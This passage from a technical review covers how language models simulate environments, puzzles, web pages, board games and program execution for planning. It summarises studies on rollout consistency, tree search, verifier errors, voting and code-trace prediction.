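An agent, such as GPT-5, chooses an action, and the fine-tuned model predicts what the agent would see next. The agent responds to that prediction, and so on until the episode ends. The researchers then take the list of actions and carry it out in the real environment, whatever the real environment shows along the way. They divide the success rate of these replays by the success rate the agent achieves when it works in the real environment from the start:

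$$\text{consistency ratio} = \frac{\text{success of imagined plans on replay}}{\text{success in the real environment}}$$

The table gives averages over seven agents.

| Environment | One-step accuracy | Success inside the world model | Success on replay | Success in the real environment | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% | 0.96 |
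| SciWorld (science tasks) | 98.6% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 45.4% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 70.6% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 99.5% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 0.67 |

The first three ratios are high, so a small model with the right training can support multi-step plans that mostly work. But the ratio measures whether tasks succeed, and a plan can succeed even if many of the predicted states were wrong. For example, if the world model wrongly predicts a spoon in a drawer that the agent never opens, the plan can still work.

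At 70.6% accuracy per step, the compounding formula implies that half of all TextWorld rollouts should contain a wrong state after two steps, yet the ratio is 0.92. This is partly because the one-step test requires an exact match, and TextWorld can describe the same state in different words. Other errors must have been real but harmless to the task.

A model can also get a ratio of 1 while failing almost every task. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 7.69% of ALFWorld tasks under all three conditions, so its ratio was a perfect 1. In SciWorld, GPT-4.1 scored 1.07 because its imagined plans succeeded slightly more often than its real attempts. The ratio doesn't measure whether the same tasks succeeded both times.

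A plan's success inside the world model doesn't always match its success when replayed in the real environment. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent in TextWorld, every episode succeeded inside the world model, but only 69% of those plans worked on replay, so nearly a third of the successes were false. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SciWorld, plans succeeded less often inside the world model (46%) than on replay (58%).

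The ratios behind WebShop's average range from 0.16 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main difficulty is that the world model has to make up product search results, since a shop's stock can't be worked out from rules. When Li and colleagues started the rollout with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

Rollouts were also worse when an agent behaved unlike GPT-4o, whose games had supplied the training data. Weaker agents took odd actions whose results the world model had rarely seen. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, training on games played by four agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81 but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75.

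Even where long rollouts drift, a very short one can be useful. In WebShop, an agent can't undo a purchase. All seven agents succeeded more often when they used the world model to predict the outcome before checking out and kept shopping if it predicted failure. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29% to 35% with up to ten such checks.

### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

The best-known argument about long rollouts began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. The study used puzzles whose size the researchers could adjust and whose moves a simulator could check. In one of these puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles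 the number of moves.

The models included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. They did well with a few disks, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Supplying the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have a fundamental limit on reasoning, and newspapers widely reported the collapse.

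*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a breakdown. Qwen3-4B, with thinking mode off, solved the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly up to move 22. At move 23 it put disk 5 on a peg that already held the smaller disk 3. It continued with invalid moves for another 40 steps. At move 63, less than halfway through the shortest possible solution, its output stated that all the disks had reached the goal.

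Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. One objection was that the longer solutions didn't fit in the allowed output. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at most, and some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right, although the sample was small. A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out all 32,767 moves itself.

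The length objection explains less than it first seemed to. Lawsen originally assumed that models repeat the whole list of moves as they reason, which would have used up the space at six or seven disks, but withdrew this in the revised version. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues pointed out that the first wrong move usually comes early, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. They removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

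In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Towers of Hanoi a few moves at a time, starting each new request from the position it had reached. Each answer was short, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, problems began at four disks. The pair made mostly legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

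The objection about river crossings was more damaging. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is also present. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but Shojaee and colleagues had included such cases and given the models a zero on them. In the later version, they drop those cases but argue that the conclusion stands, because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

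That defence didn't hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested it only on solvable puzzles, it easily solved the small ones with a two-person boat, and it also solved ones with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. In this puzzle, finding a solution was evidently harder than carrying out a long one.

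The "collapse" in the Tower of Hanoi is also partly an effect of puzzle length. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant accuracy of 99.3% per move would produce that score, along with 81% for five disks, 43% for seven, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten. These predicted scores fall steeply because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the accuracy per move stays the same.

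But a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. If every move carried the same risk, the number of disks wouldn't affect the model's chance of reaching move 50. Random token selection doesn't explain the failures either. DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with the randomness turned off, failing every eight-disk puzzle.

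### A million moves, and a few hard ones

If errors are rare and independent, asking the model the same question several times and taking a vote can remove them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for a Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used separate model calls for each move, discarded answers that looked suspicious, and repeated the question until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

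The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose the model is wrong with probability $e$, always gives the same wrong answer, and makes its errors independently from one vote to the next. The chance that the wrong answer is the first to lead by $k$ votes is

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{x^k}{1+x^k}, \qquad x = \frac{e}{1-e}$$

If each attempt at a move is wrong 8% of the time, requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes would still leave nearly 700 mistakes in a million moves. Requiring a lead of eight would make the whole run succeed more than 99% of the time. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the exponential decay LeCun describes isn't inevitable when each step can be attempted several times and the answers compared.

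By the same formula, voting makes a wrong answer more likely when $e$ is above one half. At an error rate of 60%, an answer that leads by three votes is wrong 77% of the time, and one that leads by eight is wrong 96% of the time.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that errors were concentrated on a few moves in Checkers Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces swap places. They gave the models the solution method and asked for one move and the resulting state per call. Most moves were almost free of errors, but on a few of them o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on larger boards. In the Tower of Hanoi, by comparison, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every move with up to 12 disks. Each call included only the current state, so later calls could not reveal an earlier mistake.

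One remedy is to have the model look several moves ahead when its votes disagree, and to combine these short rollouts with others that began one move earlier. A wrong move may lead to an obvious contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to revise it. Looking eight moves ahead made o4-mini slightly less accurate on easy moves but more accurate on the hardest ones. It could then solve boards with 13 pieces a side, which take 195 moves, whereas one-move calls failed beyond 11 pieces a side. Self-conditioning also helped GPT-5.2, which tended to get later moves right if the first move of a rollout was right. The hard moves differed from model to model, so combining votes from several models might remove errors that more votes from the same model would only reinforce.

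## Tree search over imagined futures

A chain of thought usually follows one future at a time, but choosing between actions means comparing several. The standard tool for this is a tree, in which each node is a situation and each branch is an action available there. Chess programs have searched such trees for decades, using exact rules to work out every position. When a language model predicts each situation instead, its mistakes enter the search, which can amplify their effect.

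### One model as agent, simulator and judge

In Hao and colleagues' method, Reasoning via Planning, the same language model proposes actions, writes out the state it predicts after each one, and helps score the result. Hu and Shu see the predicted states as the crucial addition, because a planning algorithm needs them to explore alternatives.

The algorithm is *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree over many iterations and spends most of them on promising branches. Each iteration has four phases:

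1. *Selection.* Start from the present state and follow the most promising actions to the edge of the tree.
2. *Expansion.* List possible actions there and have the model predict the state after each one.
3. *Simulation.* Continue from a new state, taking the action with the best immediate score each time, until the rollout reaches the goal or a depth limit.
4. *Back-propagation.* Use the rewards along that path to update $Q(s,a)$, the estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

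At each state, the selection phase gives every action a total and follows the action with the highest one:

$$U_a = Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{(\ln n)/n_a}$$

$n$ is the number of visits to state $s$, $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried action $a$ there, and $w$ sets how strongly the search favours actions it has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a state 10 times, trying one action nine times ($Q$ = 0.8) and another once ($Q$ = 0.5). With $w$ = 1, the totals are 1.31 and 2.02, so the search tries the second action next.

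On blocks problems, LLaMA-33B with 20 iterations of tree search solved every problem that needed two moves, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. Without search, the same model solved 17%, 2% and none, and GPT-4 solved 50%, 63% and 40%. In a larger test, Llama-2 70B solved 51% of all problems with 10 iterations of search and 5% without it, but even with search it solved only 9% of those that needed 12 moves.

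Part of the gain came from the rules of the blocks world. In maths problems the model proposed the actions, as the method intends, but for blocks the researchers generated the legal moves from the rules. This list of moves can still be wrong if the model predicts the state incorrectly. For example, if the model predicts the state after lifting A off B but leaves in the fact "the hand is empty", the rules will allow "unstack B from C", the same illegal move as in the faulty three-block plan.

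### Branching over text

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a looser method, *Tree of Thoughts*, at about the same time. Each node contains the problem and the text written so far, and each branch adds a "thought", such as an equation, a crossword answer or a plan for an essay. In planning problems, a thought may be one action or several related ones, according to *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026). The text doesn't have to describe the resulting state. "Take A off B, take B off C" would be an acceptable node, although it doesn't mention that the hand is full after the first action.

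In some tasks, the thoughts include the state anyway. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Each thought is an equation followed by the remaining numbers, which are the complete state. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10. GPT-4 proposed the equations, rated each position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and kept the best five at each step. It solved 74% of 100 hard games this way, compared with 4% using an ordinary chain of thought. With 100 chains per game, at least one chain was right in 49% of games. About 60% of the ordinary chains had failed by the end of the first equation, so it helped to keep several first equations under consideration.

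Both methods use unverified model output at several points.

| Part of the search | Reasoning via Planning, on blocks | Tree of Thoughts, on the Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Rules list the legal moves, but for a predicted state | **Unverified:** GPT-4 proposes equations |
| Next state | **Unverified:** the model predicts which facts change | **Unverified:** GPT-4 writes the remaining numbers |
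| Score | **Unverified:** the model's probability for the action, plus a count of goals met in the predicted state | **Unverified:** GPT-4's rating of the position |
| Reaching the goal | A comparison of the goal with the predicted state | **Unverified:** GPT-4 writes the final equation |
| Checking the real answer | After the search, for the benchmark score | After the search, for the benchmark score |

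### Why search selects the simulator's errors

Suppose a model proposes 100 plans, of which 2 are valid, and a simulator accepts 95% of valid plans and 5% of invalid ones. On average it accepts 1.9 valid plans and 4.9 invalid ones, so only about 28% of the accepted plans are valid. If $\pi$ is the share of valid plans among the candidates, $v$ the acceptance rate for valid plans and $f$ the acceptance rate for invalid ones, then

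$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi v}{\pi v + (1-\pi) f}$$

Cutting false acceptances from 5% to 0.5% raises the share of accepted plans that are valid to about 79%. Accepting every valid plan, with $f$ still at 5%, would raise it only to 29%. When valid plans are rare, the rate of false acceptances matters far more than the rate of false rejections. Valid plans usually become rarer as plans get longer, because there are more steps that can fail. If only 2 in 1,000 plans were valid, about 4% of the plans the original simulator accepted would be valid.

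Many searches choose the plan with the highest score, but that score tends to be too high. If 100 plans are equally bad and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors, the top score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be about 3.2. Hao and colleagues usually got their best results by returning the path with the highest reward in any iteration, which is subject to this bias.

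Simulator errors can also create shortcuts. The faulty plan for reversing the three-block tower takes five moves, and the correct one takes six. If the simulator allows the hand to hold two blocks, a planner that favors short plans will choose the faulty one. Average one-step accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a simulator is for planning, because the search tends to select transitions where an error makes a plan look better.

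As with voting, checking a plan twice helps only if the two checks fail independently. In the first example, about 88% of accepted plans would be valid if each had to pass two independent checks, but a model that overlooks the full hand once may well overlook it again.

A judge can also discard good branches. Yao and colleagues tested their method on small crosswords, where the search abandoned a branch if GPT-4 considered any remaining clue impossible. GPT-4 took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda". Without this pruning, the search came across correct solutions to 4 of 20 puzzles, including 3 that it missed with pruning. Pruning still raised the overall share of correct words from 41.5% to 60%.

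### How accurate the judge has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how the value of search depends on the judge's accuracy. They had CodeLlama-13B write database queries and short programs for maths problems. They compared tree search with *re-ranking*, in which the model writes several complete programs and the judge picks one, and with repeated correction of a single program. To vary accuracy, they built artificial judges by taking scores based on the right answer and inverting a chosen share at random.

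Tree search did worse than both simpler methods when its judges were at most 80% accurate. At 90% accuracy, its results improved sharply and it began to beat them. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. The accuracy needed depends on how rare good candidates are, so 90% isn't a general threshold. Real judges also make systematic errors, which a search can exploit more easily than random ones.

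The real judges mostly fell short. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on database queries and 94% on maths. CodeLlama-13B did much worse. In half of a sample of 50 mistakes, it had given the higher score to a query that wouldn't run. When the researchers ran each query and gave the judge the result, CodeLlama's accuracy on one set of databases rose from 58% to 84%.

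Even with this help, tree search didn't significantly beat re-ranking. With a fine-tuned judge that saw the results, tree search got 67.5% of the queries in that set right and re-ranking got 70.3%. With a perfect judge, tree search scored higher, at 76.2% to re-ranking's 71.0%. Chen and colleagues found that once an incorrect partial program had a high score, the search explored little else.

More search can make the problem worse. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) had 7-billion-parameter models write solutions step by step and used a trained verifier to choose which partial solutions to continue. They compared this with generating many complete solutions independently, and counted a problem as solved if any solution was correct.

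Guided search was ahead with one solution per problem but behind with 32. With one kind of judge, guided search's advantage fell from 11.6 percentage points to −3.1 on the easiest competition problems and from 7.0 to −23.9 on the hardest. In 77 to 89% of the failed searches with this judge, at least one step included partial solutions that could still have led to the right answer, but the judge rejected them all.

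This comparison gives independent sampling an advantage, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that this is hard without a reliable check. Sampling produced a correct answer to nearly every problem, but majority voting and a learned judge both stopped improving before 100 samples. A judge's errors limit how much extra sampling can achieve, whether the judge is used during the search or after it.

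### Plans that must pass a checker

A sound external verifier reduces the false-acceptance rate to zero. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose a loop in which a language model writes a plan, a tool such as VAL checks it, and the model tries again using the errors the tool reports. Any plan that passes is valid under the rules supplied to the tool, so the loop succeeds if the model eventually produces a valid plan.

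In the blocks world, this loop solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds, while GPT-4 alone solved about 35% in these tests. On a version of the same problems with misleading names, the loop solved only about 10%. The checker was just as reliable on these problems, but the model seldom produced a valid plan for it to accept.

Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 did worse at colouring graphs when it criticised its own answers, because it rejected correct colourings and then produced wrong ones. They also describe the tree in Tree of Thoughts as a way to generate varied prompts rather than a real search. In their view, any guarantee of correct answers in the Game of 24 exists because the arithmetic is easy to check outside the model.

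The paper's claim that language models can't plan now looks wrong, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 have since written hundreds of validated plans unaided. Its argument for external verification doesn't depend on that claim, since even a strong planner benefits from a check that never accepts an illegal move. But if the checker's rules contain an error, it will approve plans that fail in the real world. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could help draft the rules for a new domain, provided that experts correct them.

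### Imagining the next web page

Ordinary tree search is risky on real websites because it has to go back and try other branches, and an agent can't always undo an order or restore a deleted account. No one has a full set of rules for the web, so a search can't run on an exact simulation either. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the results of actions before the agent takes them. For each candidate click or text entry, the model describes how the page would change. GPT-4o then rates the predicted outcome as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent takes the best action, observes the real page and repeats the process.

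The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three benchmarks. The first runs on copies of websites that researchers can reset, and the other two use live sites.

| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting without lookahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Tree search on the actual pages | 26.2 | – | – |
| Imagined by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Imagined by Dreamer-7B | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
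| Imagined by Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |

Searching over imagined outcomes gave much of the benefit of real search on the resettable sites in about a quarter of the time. The simulator's quality mattered. Using Qwen2-VL-7B as the simulator was no better than acting without lookahead on two of the benchmarks. Dreamer-7B, the same model after training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, came close to GPT-4o. Scoring the candidate actions directly, without imagining their results, gave only a small improvement. The differences on the live sites are uncertain because those tests had only about 100 tasks each.

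These gains came from looking one step ahead. When GPT-4o simulated two or three steps, performance declined but was still better than without lookahead. Gu and colleagues traced the decline to actions that the model generated partway through a rollout. It tended to generate whatever action would finish the task, even if the page it had predicted had no button for that action. As a result, every simulated future looked fairly successful, and the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

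An agent also has to know how to use a prediction. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) let agents choose when to consult a world model. The agents hesitated, analysed too much and misread the simulations. They also had trouble separating imagined events from real ones.

### Chess without a game engine

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that a language model can support deep search. The team trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer on text about board games. Given a position and a move, the model writes the new position, lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each. It also detects when the game is over. Monte Carlo tree search normally gets the rules from a game engine, but in chess this model replaced the engine completely.

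The model updated the position correctly in essentially every case on a set of chess puzzles, and in 99.6% of cases on randomly generated boards that wouldn't occur in a normal game. Even at the lower rate, a line of ten moves would be right about 96% of the time if errors were independent. When the model's output broke the required format, the search gave that branch a value of minus infinity and never returned to it. This check didn't catch boards that were well-formed but wrong, so the search still depended on the model getting nearly every board right.

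The table gives estimated chess strength on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player.

| Player | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| The model without search | 2923 |
| With 100 simulations per move | 2988 |
| With 500 | 3131 |
| With 2,000 | 3209 |
| The chess engine Stockfish at its highest tested setting | 3474 |

More search kept making the model stronger, which didn't happen with WebDreamer's longer rollouts or on Yu and colleagues' maths problems. The absolute ratings are approximate because they are anchored to fast games that the model couldn't play in time. But the ranking comes from thousands of games between these players and others.

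The model had advantages that a chatbot planning someone's week would lack. Chess has exact rules and no hidden information, so a program can generate unlimited correct training examples. The model learned to judge positions from values that Stockfish supplied. The players also made their moves on a real board, so a simulation error couldn't carry over to the next turn. In Hex, another board game, the researchers hadn't trained the model enough to track the board, so they had to use a game engine instead.

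So search over a learned simulator can work very well. The chess result shows that language models aren't inherently unsuited to it, but not that a general-purpose model is accurate enough. The median model on EnvSimBench got about a third of single-change tool calls wrong, roughly 90 times the chess model's error rate on random boards, although the two tests differ in many ways.

### Searching inside one chain of thought

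Reasoning models often consider several options within a single chain, without a separate program to manage a tree. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) represented the reasoning of frontier models on maths problems as trees and measured their width and depth. Planning, exploration and verification took up similar shares of the reasoning in each model. But the branches of a maths solution are lines of argument, so they don't show that a model is predicting the effects of actions.

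Board games offer a more direct test. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board, where a player may use any empty cell. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to extract every move the models considered and the replies they expected. On average, a model's longest line of play reached only 1.8 moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Earlier studies estimated 4 to 6 for human players, but based this on the moves people chose rather than on written reasoning.

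Models that searched more also won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, built larger trees and had a higher win rate at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Across models, considering more first moves predicted success. Looking further ahead made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the number of first moves considered.

They then asked which parts of the tree determined the move. One statistical model passed values up from the ends of the written lines, assuming that each side picks its best option. Another used only the board position right after each candidate move. This second model predicted every language model's choices better. In the 1,748 cases where the two disagreed and one was right, the second was right 1,236 times.

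An editing experiment on three models supported this. Deleting everything about the chosen move from the reasoning made the model pick a different move in 32 to 60% of cases, so the reasoning affected the choice. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects reduced that rate to between 2.5 and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no difference.

The short-sightedness may be reasonable. If predicted boards become less reliable with depth, ignoring the distant ones avoids the selection problem, a possibility Chen and colleagues mention. The written trees are also incomplete. A line with only one expected reply gives little information about what would happen after the best reply, so a sensible player might largely discount it. The finding comes from a single game, and the study leaves out the strongest proprietary models because their developers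 release only summaries of the models' reasoning.

Training can teach a model to search within its own text. Schultz and colleagues fine-tuned their chess model on written-out search trees that correctly carried values from later positions back to the first move. The model then searched in a single call, and it played better as they allowed it a broader and deeper tree. Ordinary reasoning training mostly rewards the final answer, so it does little to teach a model to use the deep lines it writes.

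It is less clear whether an external tree still helps a model that already reasons at length. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) credits tree search with leading results on two maths benchmarks, but tries to reduce the computation it needs by branching only where the next step is uncertain. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that explicit search directs computation towards promising branches but does not guarantee recovery from errors. Neither paper settles how a tree would compare with giving a 2026 reasoning model the same amount of extra computation. One practical advantage of an external tree is that a program can check each state before the search builds on it, whereas a model writing a single chain continues from whatever it has just written.

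## Executing programs by prediction and writing simulators in code

A program that applies exact rules never drifts, which makes code an appealing remedy for unreliable rollouts. A language model can use code in two ways, and researchers call both of them rollouts. It can predict line by line what an existing program will do, without running it, or it can write a program that simulates part of the world, which a computer then runs. When the model predicts execution, it is given the right rules but may misapply them. Writing a simulator avoids that error because the computer applies the rules exactly, but the model may have got the rules wrong.

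### A loop, line by line

Here is a short program that adds up the numbers in a list that are greater than 1.

```python
1  total = 0
2  for n in [3, 1, 2]:
3      if n > 1:
4          total = total + n
5  print(total)
```

An *execution trace* lists each line as it runs, with the values of the variables afterwards.

| Step | Line | What happens | `n` | `total` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The total starts at 0 | – | 0 |
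| 2 | 2 | Take the first number | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 > 1 is true, so go on to line 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | Add 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | Take the next number | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 > 1 is false, so go back to line 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | Take the next number | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 > 1 is true, so go on to line 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | Add 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | No numbers are left, so go on to line 5 | 2 | 5 |
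| 11 | 5 | Print 5 | 2 | 5 |

The state consists of the values of the variables and the current place in the program, and a model has to predict both at every step. If it wrongly went to line 4 after step 6, it would add 1 and eventually print 6, even though every row after the mistake would follow correctly from the one before. The length of the trace also depends on the data, so the same five lines would take thousands of steps with a list of a thousand numbers.

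### From scratchpads to training on traces

*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) credits Maxwell Nye and colleagues with the idea of teaching transformers to write such tables. In 2021, Nye's team trained models to use a "scratchpad" to write down the lines visited and the intermediate values, which worked better than predicting a function's output directly.

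Models that could follow simple code still took shortcuts. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four other models to work out what programs would return. The better models handled long lists of additions and assignments fairly well, but their accuracy fell steeply once loops were nested more than two deep. GPT-4 sometimes guessed the result of a deeply nested loop from its pattern. When GPT-3.5 had to simulate a sorting procedure on 40 numbers, it often skipped the steps and wrote out the sorted list. La Malfa and colleagues call this "lazy execution", and it gives the wrong answer if a bug stops the code from sorting correctly. A prompt telling the model to run every line in order improved GPT-4's results but not those of LLaMA3-70B.

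CRUXEval has been the standard test of this ability. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, short enough for an undergraduate-level programmer to work out mentally. A model either predicts the output for a given input or finds an input that produces a given output. The functions are self-contained, unlike EnvSimBench's tool calls, which sometimes depended on the current time.

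In September 2025 Meta released the Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions, as well as from competition programs and the tests of real software projects (*CWM*, 2025). In each trace, the model learned to predict the local variables, then the next line to run, then the variables again, with an ellipsis in place of any value that had not changed.

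On CRUXEval's output questions, the model was right 87.7% of the time when it wrote a full trace and 66.6% when it answered immediately. Reasoning in ordinary language raised accuracy to 94.3% but took more than twice as many tokens as the full trace. In a separate run, 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines in the model's traces exactly matched those from the program's actual execution.

The team also trained smaller models with and without the traces. Adding traces raised accuracy at predicting program output from 44.6% to 73.9%, but the share of real software bugs the models could fix barely changed, from 18.6% to 18.4%. Training on traces also isn't the only way to learn to predict how programs behave. Qwen3-32B, a general reasoning model, matched the Code World Model at judging whether small programs would ever stop, with both right about 94% of the time.

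Beck and colleagues extended the training so that a model can jump ahead. A user can ask for the state at a chosen later line, as a programmer would with a debugger, without having the model write everything in between. Their 32-billion-parameter model predicted the next state correctly more than 90% of the time for each of the main commands. A model like this can simulate unfinished code that a computer could not run, but then there is nothing to check the prediction against.

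### Losing the place in the program

The Code World Model often fails because it loses its place in the program, rather than because it updates the variables incorrectly. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave it programs that shuffle the values of five variables up to 128 times. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. In most failures, it had written a line that wasn't the next line of the program, and this error corrupted every later state. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step and let the model predict only the values, it got 90% of the 128-step runs right, which corresponds to about 99.9% accuracy per step. The taxi network had a similar weakness, since it represented the streets well but did not reliably track its position.

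Text values caused a different problem, making up 46% of CRUXEval's outputs but 73% of the model's wrong answers. Rahmani tested this by nesting five simple functions. With numbers, lists and other non-text values, the model got all 70 examples right. With text it got only 25% right, although it handled the individual text functions correctly 95.3% of the time on average. If its errors on the five functions had been independent, it would have got about 79% right.

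Rahmani blames tokenization. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but inside "a-.-.b" they merge with their neighbours into different tokens, so a model may fail to recognize the separator. The gap between 79% and 25% suggests that each operation produces text that is harder for the model to process than the examples used to test functions individually.

CRUXEval is now too easy to show differences between good models, and scores on it don't carry over to ordinary software. In *Evaluating LLMs Code Reasoning Under Real-World Context* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted 88.9% of outputs on CRUXEval but only 34.1% on code from real projects.

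The newest broad test is *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026). Its 400 cases are built mostly from difficult programming-contest solutions, and the models could not run code. For each case, a model predicts the final output for two inputs, one that needs a short run and one that needs a longer run. For the longer run, it also predicts the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after that loop ends. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

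| Model | Output, short run | Output, long run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |

Every model in the table predicted the final output of the long run correctly more often than the state that came before it. This is partly because a state answer must get several values right at once, but some final outputs can also be calculated with a shortcut. One program reads "01" repeated 501 times, updates a few counts after each character, and prints 251,502. For this repeating pattern, the printed total after an even number $n$ of characters is $n(n+2)/4$, so a model that finds the formula can calculate $1002 \times 1004 / 4$ without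 simulating the loop. Asking for the values midway makes such shortcuts harder to use, though in this program those values also follow a formula.

Across all the matched pairs in Python, moving to the longer input turned 528 right answers into wrong ones and 147 wrong answers into right ones. The longer inputs also take the programs through different branches and produce different kinds of output, so *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* doesn't attribute the whole drop to length. On 30 inputs to a library function that optimises flows through a network, the best model setting got 6 of 120 questions right and the others got none. The test didn't include GPT-6 or the latest Claude models.

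A computer can answer all of these questions by running the code. *Codoku* (2026) reports that a GLM 5.2 agent that could run programs solved all 1,600 CRUXEval tasks within five minutes each. Predicting execution is therefore mainly useful when running the program is impossible, dangerous or slow, or when researchers want to measure how well a model tracks state.

Exact execution also reproduces every mistake in the code. *DuET* (2026) compares two ways of predicting what a correct program should output: running code that a model has written, and having a model work through looser pseudocode without running it. For runs of up to about 100 steps, the second method often did better, presumably because a model can pass over a small mistake that a computer would execute as written. On longer runs, the model's own errors dominated.

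### Two programs that fit the same data

When a model writes a simulator, the quality of the rollout depends on the rules it writes. Suppose a game piece stands on one of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, and an agent has pressed "right" with the piece on three different cells. Here are two programs a model might write to explain what happened.

| Cell before pressing "right" | Observed next cell | Wall: `min(x + 1, 9)` | Wrap-around: `(x + 1) % 10` |
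|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | Not tried | 9 | 0 |

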